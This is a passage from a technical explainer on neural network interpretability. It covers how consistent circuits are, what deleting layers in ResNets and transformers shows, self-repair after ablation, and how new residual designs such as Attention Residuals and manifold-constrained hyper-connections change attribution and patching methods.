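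A circuit might differ from one prompt to the next, or appear in unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks that included addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification.

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which takes too long for this many circuits of this size. The researchers used two faster methods that estimate its result. One of them, EAP-IG, multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the slope of the output with respect to that component. If the activations differ by 2 and the output changes by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 1. Because the slope isn't constant, EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two activations.

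For each example of a task, the researchers took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers, and once with single MLP neurons. The table shows the results for EAP-IG.

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
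| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own, because the circuits shared most of their components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Every later layer can read an MLP layer's output, so it isn't surprising that many tasks depend on the same MLP layers.

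Circuits of neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy. That fits the earlier finding that models perform this task mostly with attention heads.

The choice of method also mattered, as EAP-IG and relevance patching produced quite different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A circuit found by one of these methods is therefore not necessarily the only set of components that could explain a behaviour.

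Li and Subramani also traced circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. These were about as specific as circuits made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

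## What does removing a layer show?

Removing one layer from a sequential network usually ruins its output, whereas most transformers and ResNets can lose a layer with little change. The size of the change is an unreliable measure of how much the layer contributes. It can overstate a layer's importance in a sequential network, because the removal also gives the next layer input that it never learned to handle, and understate it in a network with skip connections, because later layers can partly make up for the missing one.

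### Deleting layers from VGG and ResNet

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Veit and colleagues (2016) trained a 15-layer VGG and a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet on CIFAR-10, then deleted parts of each network without further training. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that any layer could take the output of any other. In the ResNet, they deleted a block by removing its convolutions and keeping the skip connection, which turns y = x + f(x) into y = x.

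Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, or one image in ten. In a ResNet with 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that shrink the grid, where a deletion had a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

We learn little about what a layer did from the fact that VGG collapses without it. Channel 5 may stand for vertical edges in one layer and patches of green in the next, because the architecture doesn't require a channel to represent the same thing in neighbouring layers. A layer that only reordered the channels would therefore seem just as essential as one that detected curves.

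Veit and colleagues also deleted several ResNet blocks at once. The error rose smoothly, from about 6% for the full network to about 20% with 10 blocks missing, and performance had dropped severely by the time 20 were gone. When they instead swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, the error also rose gradually as the order became more disturbed.

### Counting the paths

To explain these results, Veit and colleagues described a ResNet as a collection of paths. At each block, information can go through the function or skip it, so a network with three blocks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. They are easiest to see if each function is just a matrix F and each skip connection is the identity matrix I:

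(I + F_3)(I + F_2)(I + F_1) = I + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + F_2 F_1 + F_3 F_1 + F_3 F_2 + F_3 F_2 F_1

Deleting block 2 removes the four terms that contain F_2 and leaves I, F_1, F_3 and F_3 F_1. In general, a network with n blocks has 2^n paths, and deleting one block leaves 2^(n-1). Deleting 10 of 54 blocks leaves only one in 1,024 of the paths, but that is still 2^44, or about 18 trillion. VGG has a single path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

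Most paths in the 54-block network go through about half of the blocks, and over 95% go through 19 to 35. But these typical paths contributed little to training. When Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along single paths, it shrank exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that the average path went through 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training.

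Short paths are also more likely to survive a deletion. If we delete d of n blocks, the share of paths through x blocks that remains is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 of 54 blocks gone, about 10% of the paths through 10 blocks remain, but only about 0.04% of the paths through 27.

### Is a ResNet an ensemble?

Veit and colleagues concluded that ResNets behave like ensembles of shallow networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, and its performance declines smoothly as you remove networks. They added that a ResNet isn't strictly an ensemble, and the differences matter for interpretation.

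The 2^54 paths are far from independent, because they share the weights of just 54 blocks. They also interact. Each block applies its ReLUs to the combined output of all earlier paths, so each path's contribution depends on which others are present. The number of paths is also a poor guide to performance. Deleting 20 blocks still leaves 2^34 paths, about 17 billion. An ensemble with that many independent members left would work about as well as before, but the ResNet performed noticeably worse.

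Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble view by making ResNets shallower and giving each block several functions in parallel. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer ResNets with the same number of weights had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. They regard this as support for the ensemble view, but a shallow network could match a deep one's accuracy even if the deep one didn't work like a set of shallow ones. Some depth was still necessary, since an 8-layer version with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37%.

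Each block changes the running sum only a little, so when one is removed, the next block still receives roughly the input it was trained to handle. This is enough to explain the deletion results.

### Deleting and reordering blocks in language models

In transformers, researchers usually delete a whole block, meaning an attention layer together with its MLP layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) did this and found that only the first block was crucial. Deleting any other block barely raised the model's perplexity.

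In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping two blocks in the middle did less harm than deleting one.

The exceptions were at the two ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first block made the models spread their predictions over many tokens, almost like random guessing. Lad and colleagues think of this block as an extension of the embedding, because all later blocks depend on its output. Swapping the last two blocks was similarly destructive in Pythia, but mostly preserved GPT-2's predictions. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 is more robust partly because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.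 They also hypothesize that transformers form ensembles as ResNets do, but the same objections apply.

The first blocks are still essential in much larger models. Chen and Wei deleted single blocks from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 80 blocks each. Deleting one of the earliest blocks raised perplexity above 10,000.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many middle blocks at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks, and in BERT-Large, which has 24. They compared six changes, listed here from most to least harmful:

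1. replacing every middle block with a copy of the central one
2. skipping the middle blocks
3. running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
4. running them in reverse order
5. running them in random order
6. running them in parallel three times, feeding the average back in each time

Replacing the middle blocks with copies of one of them worked worse than removing the middle blocks entirely. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated block pushed the stream further and further from the values that later blocks normally receive. The middle blocks therefore seem to do different work, although they read and write in compatible ways. The researchers suspect that skip connections cause this compatibility, but they didn't test models without them.

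Layer order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. In one word problem, the parallel version of Llama 2 correctly set up 3 × $16.50 but answered $50.50 instead of $49.50. Changing the order harmed Pythia 6.9B more than Llama 2 or Mistral 7B.

Which blocks look redundant also depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes replacement, which uses one block's weights in another block's place as well as its own, from interchange, which swaps two blocks. In Qwen3-8B, removing the block that looked most redundant under interchange raised perplexity by 2.5%, compared with 9.6% for the block chosen using CKA, which compares activations. With three blocks removed, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that a model can do without a block. Choosing by replacement was also several times more damaging than choosing by interchange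 in Qwen3-8B, but the two did equally well in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do later blocks build on earlier ones?

A block can matter because it changes the output or because later blocks use what it wrote. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied these two effects separately in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one block at a time on ten mathematics problems and measured how much each later block's contribution to the stream changed, dividing the length of the change by the length of the original contribution. If a block normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) when an earlier block is skipped, the change has length 1 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 0.2.

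Skipping a block in the first half of the model greatly changed what later blocks did. Skipping one in the second half changed later blocks much less, but affected the model's output about as much. When the researchers skipped blocks only at earlier positions in the text and looked at the effect on later positions, the second half hardly mattered, apart from a few blocks at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token, with each block working largely independently of the others.

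*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports much the same for protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words. In a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping a large share of the blocks in the second half had little effect on later blocks. ESM3 was an exception because skipping blocks in its first half also had relatively little effect.

Late blocks can still matter despite these results. Apart from the first block, the later a block came in the language models that Chen and Wei trained themselves, the more deleting it damaged the predictions. The two kinds of study measure different things. A late block has few later blocks that could use its output, but also few that could make up for its loss.

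Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that models use more depth on harder questions, but found none in competition mathematics or in questions that require several steps. This is compatible with the finding that mathematics depends most on the order of the blocks, because a calculation may need certain blocks in a certain order even if harder calculations don't need more of them.

### Direct and indirect effects

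The total effect of removing a component is the change in the model's output when later components recompute their outputs. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect comes from the changes in later components' outputs. If we hold normalisation fixed, the direct and indirect effects on a logit add up to the total effect, because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs.

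Suppose that three components contribute to the logit of the correct answer, and we remove the first head:

| Component | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 2 | 0 |
| Later head | 1 | 2.2 |
| MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2 |

The direct effect is −2, as direct logit attribution would also give. The total effect is only −0.5, because the later head adds 1.2 more than before and the MLP layer subtracts 0.3 less. The indirect effect is therefore +1.5, which offsets three quarters of the direct effect.

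In a sequential network, an early layer affects the output only through the next layer. If all other layers kept their original outputs, removing the early layer would not change the network's output. Its direct effect is therefore zero, and its total effect is entirely indirect.

### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport someone plays. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that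 token's logit. Dropout can't be the cause, because DeepMind trained the model without it.

The same paper uses a simple formula to show why the total effect alone can mislead. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's reaction to it. If f always equals −x, the later component cancels the first, and y is 0 with or without the first. If instead f is 0 while x is present and takes on x's value when x is missing, y also stays the same. The total effect of removing the first component is therefore zero in both cases, even though in the second case that component normally supplies the whole output.

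In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, and no other component reacts, then

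change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation typically restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this figure very rough.

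Individual MLP neurons also contributed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, but the neurons that did this varied from text to text.

### Backups or counterweights?

The clearest case of apparent backups is in indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small has three main name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals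 combined.

A backup head that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing.

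*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such components already work against the removed component in the intact model, rather than becoming active only after the removal, which merely releases this opposition. Ahmad and colleagues tested four open models on judging statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied how much of the true-or-false signal these neurons carried, on a scale they call the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 the signal is gone, and at −1 the neuron has the activation it would have for the opposite statement.

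If a backup switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for each component. With b = 0 and γ = −2, for example, a component contributes −2 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and +2 when it is reversed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

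This is good evidence against a sudden switch in that one task. It is less decisive for name-mover heads, where seven of the ten the method could test fitted the pattern. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. That may be because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

Self-repair also seems to weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separates the sources of this repair in six Pythia models, again on the task of finding the right name. When the direct effect of a removal was a loss of 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters recovered the entire loss and slightly more, while the one with 12 billion was left with a loss of about 0.38. A large part of the difference came from heads that lower the logit of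 the name the model is about to predict. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so a removal had much less suppression to lift in the large model. OPT, a second family of models, showed the same trend, though only for this task.

### What to put in place of the removed part

Removing a component means giving its output some other value, and the choice affects the result. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation uses its average over many texts, and resampling uses its output on another text. Ahmad and colleagues' scale makes the differences visible. If a is a neuron's normal activation, m the midpoint between its activations on a statement and on the opposite statement, and v the new value, the dose is

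λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so m is 4. On the true statement, the methods give these doses:

| Method | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 6 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |
| Mean ablation, with an average of 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Resampling from a similar true statement | 6 | 1 |
| Resampling from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 |

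Zero ablation pushes the neuron further towards "false" here than a false statement would, rather than removing the signal. Mean ablation comes close to removing it, while resampling may leave it intact or reverse it, depending on which text the replacement value comes from. Resampling at least uses values that occur naturally, but it requires averaging over several texts. McGrath and colleagues used 15 texts for each prompt.

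Zero ablation also disturbs normalisation the most. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia 160M and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final residual stream became shorter on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling. They recommend freezing the normalisation, avoiding zero ablation, or using path patching to change only selected links.

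Replacing the output of a whole layer in a sequential network cuts off all information from the original image, whatever the layer computes and whatever replacement is used. Researchers learn more by replacing only a few of the layer's neurons or channels. In a transformer, removing a whole layer can be informative, but if the total effect is small, it is worth also measuring the direct effect and repeating the removal without the components that are likely to compensate for the missing layer.

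## What if the connection between layers is redesigned?

Several large open models of 2026 no longer pass a plain sum of earlier outputs from layer to layer. Kimi K3 weights each earlier output before adding them together, and DeepSeek-V4 keeps four streams instead of one. In both, a layer's input is still a weighted sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can divide it among components. But the weights depend on the token, so the trained parameters alone no longer determine how much one layer's output contributes to another's input.

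### Why replace a plain sum?

A standard transformer adds every layer's output to the stream with a weight of 1, so the stream tends to get longer as more layers write to it. Suppose each layer writes a vector of length 1. After 100 layers, the stream is about 10 long if these vectors are all at right angles, and about 100 long if they all point the same way. The next output is a tenth of the stream's length in the first case and a hundredth in the second. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the growth as roughly proportional to the number of layers.

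Because layers normalise the stream before reading it, each output has less influence as the stream grows. To have as much influence as an early layer, a late layer has to write a longer vector, which lengthens the stream further. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI saw this pattern in its own standard model. The team also objects that attention layers and MLP layers have to read the same sum, although different mixtures might suit them better.

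### Attention Residuals

Moonshot's solution, Attention Residuals, lets each layer weight the earlier outputs differently. It uses the softmax step of an attention head, but across layers instead of positions. Let v_0 be the embedding at one position and v_i the output of layer i at that position. The input to layer j is

z_j = α_0j v_0 + α_1j v_1 + … + α_(j-1)j v_(j-1)

where the weights α are the softmax of these scores:

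score_ij = w_j · RMSNorm(v_i)

Each layer learns its own vector w_j, which is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens because the outputs v_i do. RMSNorm keeps an output from getting a high weight just because its norm is large.

For example, suppose the embedding is (2, 0, 1), the first attention layer writes (0, 3, 0) and the first MLP layer writes (0, 0, 1). A standard transformer passes on their sum, (2, 3, 2). If the next layer instead scores these three outputs 2, 0 and 1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the layer receives (1.33, 0.27, 0.91). It gets most of the embedding but little of what the attention layer wrote. The following layer has a different w, so it can weight the same three outputs differently.

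In a model with 16 blocks, this change lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. The Kimi Team also trained a version that used the same weights for every token, and its loss was 1.749. Fixed weights, which are much easier to analyse, were therefore enough for more than half of the gain. However, DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed weights, brought no improvement in the same comparison.

The trained layers usually gave the most weight to the output just before them, but throughout the network they also gave some weight to the embedding. Attention layers spread their weights over more of the earlier outputs than MLP layers did.

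### Storing sums instead of single outputs

The full version has to keep every layer's output available for all later layers. This is expensive in large models, because developers split them across many processors and would have to send all these outputs between them. Block Attention Residuals divides the layers into groups. Within a group, outputs add up as usual, and later layers treat the finished sum as a single source. A layer therefore chooses among the embedding, the sums of the finished groups and whatever its own group has written so far. (The paper calls these groups blocks, but each one usually contains several of the attention-and-MLP pairs that go by that name elsewhere.)

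The Kimi Team tested this in a 48-billion-parameter model with 54 layers in nine groups of six, so no layer had more than ten sources. Each group starts a new sum, which also keeps the sum from growing steadily with depth. In the 16-block model, grouping layers in fours gave a loss of 1.746, keeping about two thirds of the full version's gain. Across several model sizes, the block version matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times the computation.

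Moonshot then used Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it released in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Attention Residuals add about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with layers in groups of eight. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017.

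Under this design, the first few layers can end up hardly building on one another, although they run one after the other. *DepthBench* (2026) found that until the first group was complete, layers kept reading the embedding and gave almost no weight to what their own group had written.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports a more serious problem. In its reimplementation, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers, so these layers came close to averaging their sources. A 7.6-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 18.58, compared with 17.43 for a standard transformer. But each source was a running total of all the outputs up to that point, whereas the Kimi Team's formula uses single outputs or the sums of separate groups. Neighbouring totals are nearly the same, so softmax gives them similar weights. The result is evidence against attending to running totals,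 but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 has this problem.

### Four streams in place of one

Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep several residual streams for each token. The streams all start as copies of the embedding. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, give the steps for one layer. With n streams x^(1) to x^(n), the layer first reads a weighted sum of them,

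z = p_1 x^(1) + … + p_n x^(n)

and computes its output v = f(z). Each stream s then becomes

A_s1 x^(1) + … + A_sn x^(n) + q_s v

The numbers p are the read weights, q are the write weights, and A is the mixing matrix. The model computes all of them from the current streams, so they can differ for every token and layer. The attention or MLP layer still works on one vector of the usual width. Most of the overhead comes from storing the streams and moving them in and out of memory.

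Mixing can become unstable because its effects multiply from layer to layer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, has 86 attention and MLP layers. If each mixing step enlarged the streams by 10%, they would end up at about 3,600 times their original size. DeepSeek therefore uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), in which every mixing matrix has to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1.

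With two streams, one such matrix is

A = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9]

If a coordinate is 10 in the first stream and 0 in the second, mixing changes these values to 9 and 1. Each new value is a weighted average of the old ones because each row of the matrix adds up to 1, and the total stays at 10 because each column also adds up to 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing can't amplify the streams however many layers there are. To get such a matrix, the model starts with positive numbers and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to roughly 1.

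After 20 steps with the same matrix, the two values are 5.06 and 4.94, so repeated averaging has almost erased the difference between the streams. *DepthBench* describes how repeated mixing makes earlier contributions harder to tell apart across streams. A model can avoid this by learning mixing matrices close to the identity, which keep each stream separate. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that a 0.75-billion-parameter model did this, and criticizes this outcome because the model then makes little use of the exchange between streams that hyper-connections were meant to provide.

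### One formula for all the designs

In each of these designs, the input to layer j is a weighted sum of the earlier outputs:

z_j = c_0j v_0 + c_1j v_1 + … + c_(j-1)j v_(j-1)

The Kimi Team writes standard transformers, highway networks, hyper-connections and Attention Residuals in this form, and a sequential network fits it too. Each design's equations determine its coefficients c.

| Design | Coefficient c_ij | Depends on the token? |
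|---|---|---|
| Sequential network | 1 for the layer just before, 0 for all others | No |
| Standard transformer | 1 | No |
| Highway network | T_i (1 − T_(i+1)) … (1 − T_(j-1)) | Yes |
| Full Attention Residuals | Softmax weight α_ij | Yes |
| Block Attention Residuals | Softmax weight of the group that contains layer i | Yes |
| Hyper-connections | p_j · (A_(j-1) … A_(i+1) q_i) | Yes |

In a highway network, each later layer has a gate T and keeps only a share 1 − T of what came before. In hyper-connections, layer i writes its output to the streams with weights q_i, every layer in between applies its mixing matrix, and layer j reads the result with weights p_j.

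Suppose layer 1 writes to two streams with weights (1, 0.2) and layer 2 mixes them with the matrix above. The weights become (0.92, 0.28). If layer 3 reads the streams with weights (0.2, 0.8), the coefficient is 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.41. Without mixing, it would be 0.36. With a single stream and all weights equal to 1, the formula gives the standard transformer.

The mixing matrices don't affect the embedding's coefficient. The streams start as identical copies of the embedding, and averaging identical copies changes nothing, so this coefficient is just the sum of the read weights. Mixing also leaves the total of all streams unchanged, so the total is an ordinary residual stream, except that each output is multiplied by the sum of its write weights before it is added. Researchers can add up the four streams to get something close to the old one, but a layer only reads this total if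 its read weights are all equal.

Some newer designs keep the plain sum and add to it. Luo, Cai and Hu add a softmax-weighted sum of earlier outputs to the usual stream, so c_ij is 1 + α_ij in the version that stores single outputs. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) introduces Linear Depth Memory, which adds a memory that each layer can query. In its simplest form, c_ij is 1 + k_i · q_j, where k_i is the key under which the model stores output i and q_j is the query from layer j. The full version had lower perplexity than a standard transformer, mHC and Attention Residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers can still inspect the ordinary stream in these models, but it is no longer a layer's only input.

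### Virtual weights

In the new designs, the strength of the direct link is the virtual weight multiplied by c. In the earlier example, a neuron in layer 2 added 4 to the input of a neuron in layer 9. Ignoring normalisation, if c is 0.1 for one token and 0.6 for another, the neuron adds 0.4 for the first token and 2.4 for the second.

A map of the links between two layers still has some value. For a given token, all links between the same two layers have the same c, so their relative strengths don't change. A positive link can't become negative, because softmax weights are positive and mHC has no negative read, write or mixing weights. But a map of the whole model compares links from different layers, which requires knowing c. If layer 9 hardly reads layer 2, a strong virtual weight from layer 2 may matter less than a weak one from layer 8.

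The argument that one can rotate the stream still holds, provided that all of a token's streams rotate in the same way. But rotating two streams into each other would generally require negative read or write weights, which mHC can't produce. We can renumber the streams but not blend them freely, so the division into streams is itself a kind of privileged basis.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends Attention Residuals by turning each stored output into four streams, three of which also contain information from up to 12 neighbouring positions (the current one and those before it). In an 18-billion-parameter model, the final training loss was 1.750, compared with 1.769 for Attention Residuals, 1.776 for mHC and 1.799 for the standard design. But this lets information move between positions without passing through an attention head, so a circuit that includes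 only heads and MLP layers could miss part of the route.

### Attribution, lenses and patching

Direct logit attribution still gives an exact split for a given run if we multiply each output by its coefficient in the final sum. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, an attention head wrote (0, 2, 0) and an MLP layer wrote (−0.5, 1, 1), where the last two coordinates are the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". If the coefficients are 0.5 for the head and 0.3 for the MLP layer, the head adds 1 to the logit for "Paris" and the MLP layer adds 0.3 to both logits.

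Predicting the effect of removing a component is harder, because the removal can also change the coefficients. If we leave out a whole layer's output in full Attention Residuals, the weights of the other outputs all rise by the same factor, which the normalisation that follows cancels. Removing a single head can change the proportions of the weights, because it changes the direction of its layer's output and therefore that layer's score. In hyper-connections, the model computes the read, write and mixing weights from the streams, so a removal can affect every later coefficient. Researchers have to decide whether to freeze the coefficients or let the model recompute them, because the two choices measure different effects.

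The logit lens needs a new definition as well. In Attention Residuals, there isn't one running sum to unembed after layer 20. We could unembed the input to layer 21, but that input combines the earlier outputs using weights specific to layer 21. We could instead combine the outputs so far using the final readout's weights, but the model hasn't computed those weights at that point. These two lenses may show different words.

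With hyper-connections, we can apply the unembedding to each stream separately, because every stream has the usual width. This per-stream lens could show whether the predicted words differ between streams. But a word that is readable in one stream may have little effect if later layers hardly read that stream. Combining the streams using the model's final read weights gives a single lens that is closer to the real output but hides the differences between streams.

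Patching has a similar complication. In a model with hyper-connections, a patch must replace all the streams at every position to cut off all earlier influence. With Attention Residuals, it must replace every stored output or group sum, because if only one layer's input is replaced, the next layer can still read the embedding and earlier outputs directly.

### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

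The most detailed evidence on a large model comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*. They examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 blocks, numbered from 0 to 42. At each attention and MLP layer, they calculated the effective number of streams that the layer reads from or writes to. If p_1 to p_4 are the shares of the weight that go to the four streams, this number is

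1 / (p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + p_4²)

The effective number of streams is 4 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single stream gets all the weight. On average, it was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Layers may still use all four streams, since shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective number of 1.9.

The researchers tested this by keeping only the largest weights for each token and scaling them up to keep the same total. Keeping three read weights or three write weights raised perplexity by at most 2.7%. Keeping two raised it by 12% to 14%. With only two write weights, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 95.8% to 58.2%. So the third-largest weight often matters, even though the effective number of weights is about two.

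No stream dominated the whole network. Streams 0 and 1 had the largest read weights at 32 of the 44 layers in blocks 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 layers in blocks 22 to 42. The streams also contained different vectors, and from block 1 onwards the cosine between two streams averaged 0.40, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way.

To measure the importance of mixing, Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices with the identity, without retraining the model:

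| Change to the mixing matrices | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Identity in blocks 22 to 42 | 1.9% |
| Identity in blocks 0 to 21 | 41% |
| Identity in all blocks | 42% |
| Average over many tokens in blocks 0 to 21 | 0.2% |

The streams therefore exchange information mostly in the first half of the network, and the exchange depends little on the token. This makes the network easier to interpret. In the second half, where the mixing matrices are close to the identity, the coefficient c_ij is roughly p_j · q_i, so two layers have a strong direct link only if the later one reads from the streams the earlier one wrote to.

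The read and write weights still vary, but within a text, about 87% of tokens on average had the same largest read stream at a given layer, and about 90% had the same largest write stream. We might be able to replace these weights with averages too and use a fixed c for each pair of layers. But the experiment with averages covered only the mixing matrices, so we don't know how accurate this would be.

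### Is mixing necessary?

The 41% increase shows that the finished model relies on its early mixing, but not that a model needs mixing to perform well. A model trained without it could have learned to use its streams differently. Tencent's Hy4-preview, another open model from 2026, has four streams and fixes the mixing at the identity.

Results from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, also suggest that models can do without mixing. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) adds multiple streams to OLMo 2, an open language model, and leaves its original weights unchanged. Some of the mixing matrices drifted towards the identity during training. Fixing them at the identity from the start lowered the test loss for every number of streams tested, for example from 1.35 to 1.33 with four. However,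 the original weights came from a model with one stream, so this may be weak evidence about models that have several from the start.

Smaller models can organise their streams differently from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Ekaterina Alimaskina and colleagues studied models with 120 and 360 million parameters that used hyper-connections. One stream carried most of the read and write signals and most of the interpretable features, and the streams mixed little. Initialising the streams differently from one another reduced this concentration. A model with one dominant stream is close to an ordinary transformer with some unused space, so the usual tools should work better on it than on a model whose main stream changes with depth.

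Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned text encoders to find relevant documents by matching exact words and by matching meaning, and assigned half of the streams to each method. The streams stayed similar until the last layers. With four streams in the smaller encoder, the average retrieval score rose from 0.441 to 0.453. The benefit of assigning separate roles remained when the mixing was fixed to the identity. Training can therefore give a stream a known role near the output, but that role doesn't explain what the stream does in earlier layers.

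### Ablate and rescue

Similar streams aren't necessarily interchangeable. Peng, Rai and colleagues (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026) tested this in a 781-million-parameter model with four mHC streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how much the model's predictions changed, then restored one of the two and measured again. They froze the mixing matrices at their original values throughout.

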